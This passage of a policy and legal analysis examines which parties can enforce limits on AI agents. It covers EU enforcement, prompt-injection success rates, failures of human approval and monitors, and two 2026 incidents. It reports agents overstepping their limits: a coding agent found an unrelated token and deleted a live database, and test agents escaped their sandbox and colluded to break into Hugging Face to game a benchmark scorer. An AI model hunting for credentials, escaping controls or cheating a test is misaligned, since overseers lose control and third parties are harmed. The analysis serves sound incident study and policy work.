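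*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

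The EU may not have the power to act on every incident involving an agent. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raise doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. However, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks from development as well as from sale and use.

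Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, is one of the organisations behind the letter.

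Checking those declarations takes staff. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, some of whom worked on matters other than enforcement. The office paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while the AI evaluator METR offered $200,000 to $340,000.

National authorities will supervise most builders and operators, and many countries have been slow to prepare. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

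Agent builders can now also complain to the AI Office if they believe a model developer has not met its obligations, for example on technical documentation. The email assistant's builder could do so if the developer had given it too little information about the model's weaknesses. These complaints can only be about model developers, so the builder could not use one to report a firm that ran the assistant on an administrator's account.

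## Which party can enforce a permission limit

A legal duty to limit an agent's access achieves little unless the company that bears it can enforce the limit. If an email assistant has read a malicious message and is about to forward a contract to a stranger, several companies could still stop it at different points between the model and the mail service. A limit is certain to hold if it works regardless of what text the model produces, but only likely to hold if it depends on a judgement by a model or a person.

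| Where the limit applies | Who controls it | Certain or probable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Model developer | Probable | An attacker finds wording that works, or an update weakens the training |
| Access terms and monitoring | Model developer | Certain for customers it turns away, probable for misuse it has to detect | Detection comes after the harm, or someone else runs the model |
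| Tools the developer hosts | Model developer | Certain inside the hosted environment | The customer connects outside accounts |
| Approval settings | Agent builder, operator and user | The pause is certain, the decision only probable | People approve without reading, or switch the pause off |
| Scope of the credential | Operator, from the scopes on offer | Certain | The task needs the access, or the agent finds another credential |
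| Check on each request | Tool provider | Certain if the software works | The check has a bug, or cannot tell the agent from its user |

### Repeated attempts

A limit that holds only with some probability is more likely to fail the more times it is attacked. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the email assistant.

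| | 1 email | 10 emails | 100 emails | 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model yields once in 100 attempts | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Model yields once in 1,000 attempts | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Token cannot send mail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model becomes ten times as resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, so the extra resistance may give an operator time to react.

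Real attempts are not independent. If they were, and 100 firms' assistants each yielded to one email in 100, about 63 firms would have lost mail after receiving 100 emails each. If one firm's assistant yielded every time and the other 99 never did, the average would still be one in 100, but only that one firm would lose mail, however many emails arrived.

Measurements fall between these extremes. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, 20 would have reached 98%. The formula therefore overstates the danger to some operators, though an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than it predicts.

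Operators also share a risk because attack attempts are not independent. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and, if it works, compromise every agent that summarises it.

A read-only token won't work for an assistant that answers mail, because the assistant needs permission to send, so the formula applies to it in full. A token also no longer confines an agent that finds a second credential with wider access, as one did at a company called PocketOS in 2026. In both cases, the outcome depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

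### How often current models give in

Developers now measure how well their models resist prompt injection and publish the results in system cards, their reports on tests of new models. The table shows what Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The added safeguards are probes that look for planted instructions in tool results. In the browser test, they also include a classifier, a separate model that can block the agent's actions.

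| Test | Attacks | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks from public competitions | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |
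| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older Claude model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | None |

Attacks on the same model succeeded in about one attempt in 1,000 in some tests and in more than half of attempts in another. Much of the difference comes from the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, built its benchmark from attacks that had worked against several models. It trained its automated coding attackers on the same scenarios it then used for the test. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since a real attacker seldom knows the target so well or gets so many attempts. An operator can't treat any one of these rates as the risk to its own agent.

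The coding results also depended on a decision by the developer, Anthropic. When a classifier suspects that a request concerns hacking, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, the older model answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered the remaining 369, and no attack on those succeeded. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack was on a request that the older model answered. This safeguard against misuse by customers had made the agent easier for outsiders to deceive, and only the developer could correct that.

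Other companies' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and against most of them between 24% and 53% of the time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second comparison, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on, and 19.03% succeeded when the model had full access and no review.

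Anthropic paid for that comparison, which left out the safeguards both companies build into their own browser extensions. But differences this large suggest that an operator's choice of model is itself an important precaution when an agent has to send mail.

Scores also change when the tests do. According to the news site The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark originally succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September report the figure was 4.8%, after the company added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed which of its classifiers were running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Models are improving, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

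Resistance to prompt injection doesn't help when an agent looks for a credential with broader permissions on its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Training can encourage this. Anthropic found that some exercises used to train Fable 5.1's underlying model had accidentally rewarded it for guessing credentials, and that related behaviour then appeared in exercises outside the training set. The company removed the faulty exercises from future training. An operator could have removed old passwords from the agent's reach, but it couldn't have discovered what the training rewarded.

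### Refusals, access terms and hosted tools

Training a model to refuse harmful requests matters most when the customer is the attacker, because an attacker will grant the agent whatever access it needs. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, without the additional safeguards used in its products. The model refused 90.3% of the time. A model trained to refuse more readily may also turn away security staff doing legitimate work. Anthropic reports that, of the models it tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

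A developer can restrict who uses a model instead of relying on the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos. The developer can enforce this condition with certainty on its own servers by refusing to serve organisations it has not approved, but vetting customers does not limit what their agents can access.

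Monitoring applies to customers who already have access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic keeps data from Mythos-class models for 30 days, which gives it a record to search for misuse. The company may close an account because of what it finds, though probably after the agent has acted.

A developer has firmer control over tools that it runs itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with a command line that has limited network access. A customer cannot accidentally widen that access by giving the agent an administrator's password for the customer's own laptop. But if the customer signs in to a mailbox through the hosted browser, the agent can do anything in the mailbox that its owner can. The remaining protections are then the agent's training and its requests for approval before sensitive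 steps.

### Approval settings in practice

An approval setting can make an agent pause, but it cannot guarantee what the user will decide. The builder chooses where the agent pauses, the operator may change those settings, and the user answers the prompts. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, show how this arrangement fails.

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless, but IMDA tells organisations to watch for such a low rejection rate as a warning sign. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

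Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people protecting a live database might do better, and Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published the result. Even so, the gap is wide enough to be good evidence against treating human approval as a dependable limit.

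Many users remove the pause for approval. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had also written rules that let certain commands run without approval. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code, which has nearly the same effect.

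*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approval prompts or automatic review. Most of the rules required the agent to ask for approval, and participants had approved most of the overreach that went ahead. Lawmakers who treated such users as operators and expected them to write good permission policies would probably be disappointed.

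In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions on most of its plans, so one developer's decision changed how agents ran for many operators. The review does not catch every risky action. In an earlier evaluation, its classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Anthropic's agents had attempted in real work. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic warns that people who already review every action carefully may be less safe if they switch to the classifier.

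Operators can set firmer rules that apply before the classifier. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code checks an organisation's rules for denying an action, or for always asking for approval, before the classifier evaluates it. A firm could deny a deployment command outright and leave everything else to the classifier. Such a rule covers only what its wording specifies, so an agent may be able to get the same result with a command the firm forgot to list.

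### What a credential can express

Once an operator has set a credential's scope, the limit applies without anyone having to monitor it, but operators often set it too broadly. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, lists email summarisers that can send or delete messages as a common example. It also describes how tools accumulate access, because they request more scopes as they gain features and nobody withdraws those scopes when a feature is removed. An attacker who manipulates an agent with several tools loaded gains the tools' combined powers.

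*SkillScope* (2026) tested "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent. It ran 16,743 realistic user tasks and confirmed that 7,033 of them, or 42%, triggered actions the task didn't need. The tasks were the researchers' own, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday use. Most of the unneeded actions came from the skills' written instructions, which a builder or an operator could edit without changing the model.

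Even a careful operator can choose only from the scopes that exist. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth, the standard behind consent screens such as Google's, because its scopes permit a type of operation without tying it to the details of the user's task. A scope can allow transfers from a bank account, but it cannot encode "a quarter of my Citi balance" in advance, because that amount depends on the balance when the agent makes the payment. Gmail's send scope is also too coarse, because it permits sending email without tying it to the user's task.

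The paper proposes that services should instead authorise the specific steps that a user's request implies. Between them, the services would check signed records of each step, so they could reject a payment of the wrong amount even if the agent had been deceived. This would guarantee a limit that operators now have to rely on the model to follow. But no operator could adopt this approach alone, because the services have to build the check.

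### The tool provider's check

A read-only token protects a mailbox only if the mail service checks it properly. Many agents now reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server receives the agent's request and carries it out, so it is a natural place to check the token.

Some servers check authorisation badly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier research that found servers commonly reusing a stored authorisation without checking who was making the new request. One agent could therefore act with another's authority even if a firm had given each of them a narrow token. The study also cites a test of 100 services that issue OAuth credentials, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed, though this doesn't mean an attacker could break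 into all 97. A customer can rely on a permission limit only if the provider has implemented it correctly, and usually can't inspect the provider's software to find out.

The provider can check the details of each request as well as the token. Google advises the services behind an Android app to check that these details are within expected limits. For example, a payment service could refuse a payment to a new recipient. When an agent has permission to act, this may be the last check that does not depend on the model or a tired reviewer.

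Permission limits are harder to enforce on agents that work through a browser. Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of the 30 agents in their index present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or office connection. A website that cannot tell the agent from its user has to give the agent all of the user's permissions. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify their source. Tool providers therefore need agent builders' cooperation to give agents narrower access than people.

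### What agent builders disclose

An operator choosing an agent would want to know which of these limits its builder has put in place. Staufer and colleagues looked for this information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025. For each agent, they recorded 45 items from public documents and correspondence with the companies, and they tried demonstrations where they could. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety.

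The 2025 AI Agent Index lists eight consumer agents that limit what their tools may do and nine agents with a documented sandbox or other isolation. Nine had no documented guardrails. For 25 of the 30 agents, the companies disclosed no results of internal safety tests, and only four had a system card specific to the agent. An operator cannot rely on a limit it has no way of knowing about, though some safeguards may exist without being documented, and some companies may have added both safeguards and documents since.

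Companies that sell business platforms often leave customers to set the permission limits. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the index describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandbox. HubSpot's Breeze platform requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

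Almost all 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, although nine let customers choose between developers. Tests of these three families would therefore be relevant to nearly the whole index, which supports part of the argument for regulating model developers. But the same model can run one agent that requires approval for every payment and another that never requires it. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

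### Which limits belong to whom

Only the operator can decide which mailbox the agent opens and which available scopes its token carries. The operator can also revoke the token during an attack and remove old passwords from places the agent can read. The agent builder has some of this control too, because it chooses which functions to include and sets the defaults, and the evidence on approvals suggests that many operators will not improve a bad default.

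Only the model developer can change how often its model follows planted instructions, or stop rewarding it in training for guessing passwords. The developer also decides who can use a model it hosts and which version answers a request. Most of these limits reduce the chance of a violation without ruling it out, but they are the ones that matter when an agent needs broad access to do its work.

The tool provider has to supply and enforce the scopes. A mail service could, for example, let an operator issue a token that allows sending only to addresses the firm has approved. The assistant could then answer customers on that list but not forward a contract to a stranger. If a service offers no such token, the firm has to depend on the builder's software, the model and whoever reads the drafts.

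## What two incidents of 2026 show

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. PocketOS had given the agent a task on a test copy of its system. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing without direct internet access broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In both cases, agents did far more than their operator had meant to allow. PocketOS had unknowingly left access to the live database within the agent's reach, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through the limits placed on them.

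### The deletion at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

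PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that nobody at the company knew it could also delete volumes, and that they would not have stored it if they had known. The case closely resembles the earlier hypothetical in which a coding agent finds an administrator's password in an old file.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway had other copies offsite. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. The incident therefore caused about two days of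 disruption but no permanent loss.

The agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane later asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what led to it, but the deletion itself proves that the instructions did not stop the agent. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its rules but never exceeded its access. That is correct if access means whatever Railway's software would accept, but PocketOS had meant the agent to work only on the test copy.

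### How the companies responded

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that failed, and blamed Railway for deleting data without confirmation, issuing overly powerful tokens, and keeping a volume's backups in the volume itself. Crane put off discussing Anthropic's share of the responsibility until a later article.

Railway accepted part of this. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. But Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every token has full power. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and one environment within it, such as the test copy. PocketOS's token covered the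 whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious to customers creating tokens, and that the easiest route gave them more access than the work required.

In a statement to ABC News, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. PocketOS created that token but never gave it to the agent.

ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Leib reports no reply from either. Cursor's staff have answered customers in forum threads about similar accidents. In *Critical incident*, about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder, they explained that Cursor's protection for files outside a project covers its editing tools but not terminal commands. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, they advised the user to make the agent ask before every command and said models were being trained to take more care.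 These answers leave the precautions to the user and the model developer. However, Cursor decides what its protection covers, and the PocketOS agent also used a terminal command.

### Which single precaution would have been enough

The table shows whether each precaution would have kept PocketOS's data safe if nothing else had changed. The answers are inferences from what Crane and Abdelwahab describe.

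| Party | Precaution | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (operator) | Keep the token out of files the agent could read | Yes, unless the agent found another one |
| PocketOS | Use one of Railway's narrower tokens | Only if it excluded the live system |
| PocketOS | Keep a recent backup with another company | No, but it would have shortened the disruption |
| Cursor (agent builder) | Stop terminal commands from contacting services the task did not need | Yes, if the task did not need Railway |
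| Cursor | Make a person approve each command | Only if that person noticed the danger |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Train the model to stop and ask when a credential fails | Only if the training worked on this occasion |
| Railway (tool provider) | Offer a token that can only manage domains | Yes, if PocketOS had chosen it |
| Railway | Delay every deletion by 48 hours | Yes, because PocketOS could have undone it |

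Railway's delay is the most dependable precaution in the table. It would have worked regardless of how the agent got the token, which model it ran on, or how careless the customer had been. It would also protect a customer whose own employee typed the wrong command. Railway had it in place within days, which suggests it was not expensive. But a delay only helps with actions that someone can reverse, so it would not help a firm whose email assistant had forwarded a contract to a stranger.

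PocketOS's choice of token is less clearly a mistake than Railway's reply implies. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab does not mention any limit on what they can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live system, a token confined to that system might still have been able to delete the live database. PocketOS could then have followed least privilege only with a type of token that it could not create for itself. Gmail's scopes for drafting mail create the same problem.

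Requiring approval might have stopped the deletion, because the command plainly named the operation that deletes a volume. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands. Even if it had, PocketOS could not have relied on approval alone, because most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through.

Anthropic's precaution would have the widest effect, because a model less likely to look for tokens is safer for every customer. But PocketOS could depend on this precaution least, since it was already paying for Anthropic's then-flagship model and had given the model explicit rules.

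At least three of the four companies could each have prevented the loss alone. Each can therefore truthfully point to another that might have stopped it, and the question of which one caused the deletion has no single answer. Duties that apply in advance avoid this problem. A week before the deletion, an inspector could have found that Railway's interface had no undo and that PocketOS kept an account-wide token in an ordinary file, and told each company to fix its own fault.

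### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit known security weaknesses in software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internet-connected service that OpenAI hosted.

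The agents turned the package service into a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used those credentials and further flaws to enter the company's systems. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was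 already on sale.

The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how that scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

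OpenAI at first described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". In its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI agrees that concern about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so these agents could have submitted that answer days earlier.

Many agents recognised that they were acting outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway. A few refused, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this message as authorisation, much as happens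 in prompt injection, although no attacker was involved.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators had far more material than people could read in six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. The report's count of the agents involved is probably more reliable than its account of their motives, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that sent them.

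### What OpenAI could have done

OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the package service. The managers who handled that incident did not know how significant the earlier observations were. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents were communicating again by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

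OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That would probably have been enough time to prevent the break-in, if someone had stopped the agents. But OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

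The instructions and control software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT would also have helped. In a later test, they made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But with tens of thousands of agents running, a few might still have tried, and it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them for all the others.

The agents used the package service both to communicate and to get online, so removing it would have closed that route. OpenAI could have installed the necessary packages beforehand, though this would have been less convenient. Removing the service is the closest equivalent to taking an unneeded "send" function out of an email assistant. It would probably have prevented this break-in, though such persistent agents might have found another flaw in the test environment.

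OpenAI could also have removed most of the agents' motive to cheat by leaving out the 198 benchmark tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even without them, the agents could still have escaped if something else had prompted them to. The company is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

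Outside companies had much less control. Before the break-in, the agents took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used it to reach the internet more freely. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the customer had left the application open for anyone to run code in, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. The customer could easily have closed that access, and Hugging Face could have revoked the exposed credentials if it had found them first. But neither step would have been certain to stop agents that were trying many services at once. OpenAI found that the agents used accounts on four other services during the incident. None of these companies had agreed to serve OpenAI's agents, so it would be unreasonable to make them responsible for limiting what those agents could do.

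### What each position can claim

Those who would hold the operator responsible can point out that PocketOS left a powerful token where its agent could find it. They can make a similar point about OpenAI, which as operator chose what the test environment contained and whether anyone watched it. Both operators could have prevented the harm.

The July break-in is harder to reconcile with the idea that an operator's limits will hold whatever the model does. OpenAI had not granted its agents internet access, and they got it anyway. A limit enforced by software is certain to hold only if the agent cannot find a flaw in that software. If the agent can find new flaws, the limit is another defence that will probably work but might not, and its strength depends partly on the model's capability and persistence, which the model developer largely determines.

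The conditions at OpenAI were unusual, though, because the company had asked these agents to exploit software, turned off safeguards and let some of them run for days. An assistant that summarises email is not asked to exploit software and has far less computing time, so a read-only token should still protect a mailbox much better than an instruction does. The break-in is a reason to keep using narrow credentials but add other defences.

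The best evidence for placing a duty on model developers comes from OpenAI's own review. OpenAI found that cheating by probing the test infrastructure became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. A company that bought such a model could not have discovered this from its own settings. The PocketOS incident is weaker evidence, because a single deletion cannot show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely than other models to search for a token, and Crane's account does not compare them.

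The case for dividing the duty fits the PocketOS incident well. Railway knew what its tokens could do, PocketOS knew where it kept them, and Cursor knew which commands its protections missed. It would have been fair to give each company the duty that matched its knowledge, and any of several such duties would have been enough to prevent the incident. There was little to divide in the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI had trained the model, built the test environment and launched the agents. California is suing only OpenAI over the break-in.

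The victims were also different. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS both as the company that deployed the agent and as a party it harmed. PocketOS already had a strong reason to protect its own database, so the threat of a fine might not have made it much more careful. It lacked information about the token. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to refuse the risk. An operator's self-interest protects strangers less, so a legal duty is more valuable where an agent could reach other people's systems.

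Two cases that became famous because they went badly cannot show how often agents exceed their intended access, or which party is usually at fault. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. To compare one party's limits with another's, researchers would also need records of when a limit worked, such as when a service rejected a token or a user refused a command.

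## Which party the law can reach after harm

The car-rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion were customers of PocketOS and had not chosen the companies that supplied its agent, model and cloud storage. To recover money from any of these companies, a rental firm would need a legal claim that covered that company's part in the deletion, and the company would have to be able to pay.

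### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims would rest on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. California's version of the rule, quoted in an analysis written for the state legislature, makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property.

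In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that the product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings when the maker supplied it, and that the defect caused the harm. Liability is strict if the claimant does not also have to prove that the maker was careless. But US courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful.

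Suppose an email assistant that only needs to summarise mail follows instructions in an attacker's message and forwards a client's contract. The table shows what the client would have to prove.

| Claim | Against the operator | Against the model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable firm would have given the assistant less access or supervised it more closely, and this would have prevented the leak | A reasonable developer would have trained, tested or monitored the model better, or warned customers, and this would have prevented the leak |
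| Product liability | Usually no claim, unless the firm also supplied the assistant to others or altered it substantially | The model counts as a product, it was defective when the developer supplied it, and the defect caused the leak |

The claim against the operator is easier to prove. The firm's records show that the assistant had a token that let it send mail, and a read-only token would have stopped the leak.

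A client who sues the developer has to argue from probabilities. Suppose the model followed the instructions in 2% of malicious emails, and a carefully trained one would have followed them in 1%. About half of the leaks would have happened anyway, so the client cannot show that better training would more likely than not have prevented this one. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares such problems to medical malpractice, where courts already have to decide whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

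In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior points out that a court can find fault without looking inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court can infer fault from that alone. This inference helps when a careful company's product would not have behaved that way, but is less useful for prompt injection, because even well-trained models sometimes obey a planted instruction.

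Herbosch would also treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability is traditionally strict. That category might include the training exercises that accidentally rewarded one of Anthropic's models for guessing credentials, if a claimant could link the exercises to a particular loss.

Foreseeability is a further difficulty. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that neither the user nor the developer can predict the exact steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that foreseeing the general type of failure is enough. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but not that it shows how to divide fault. For excessive permissions, foreseeing the general type of failure does seem to be enough, since warnings about them have appeared in security guidance for years.

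The rental firms would face another obstacle because US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the claimant had no contract with the defendant.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Yao recounts that the agent negotiated overnight with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

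The agent needed only a way to send messages to make this agreement, not access to a bank account. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, whether such a promise binds the user will probably depend on what authority the user delegated and whether the user set up the agent in a way that led others to rely on it. An operator who lets an agent write to strangers may therefore be giving it some power to make commitments.

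Yao compares an agent that completely departs from its task to an employee on a "frolic", who is acting for their own purposes and for whose actions the employer is usually not liable. When an agent departs in this way, the claim would shift towards strict product liability. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent left the authorised task.

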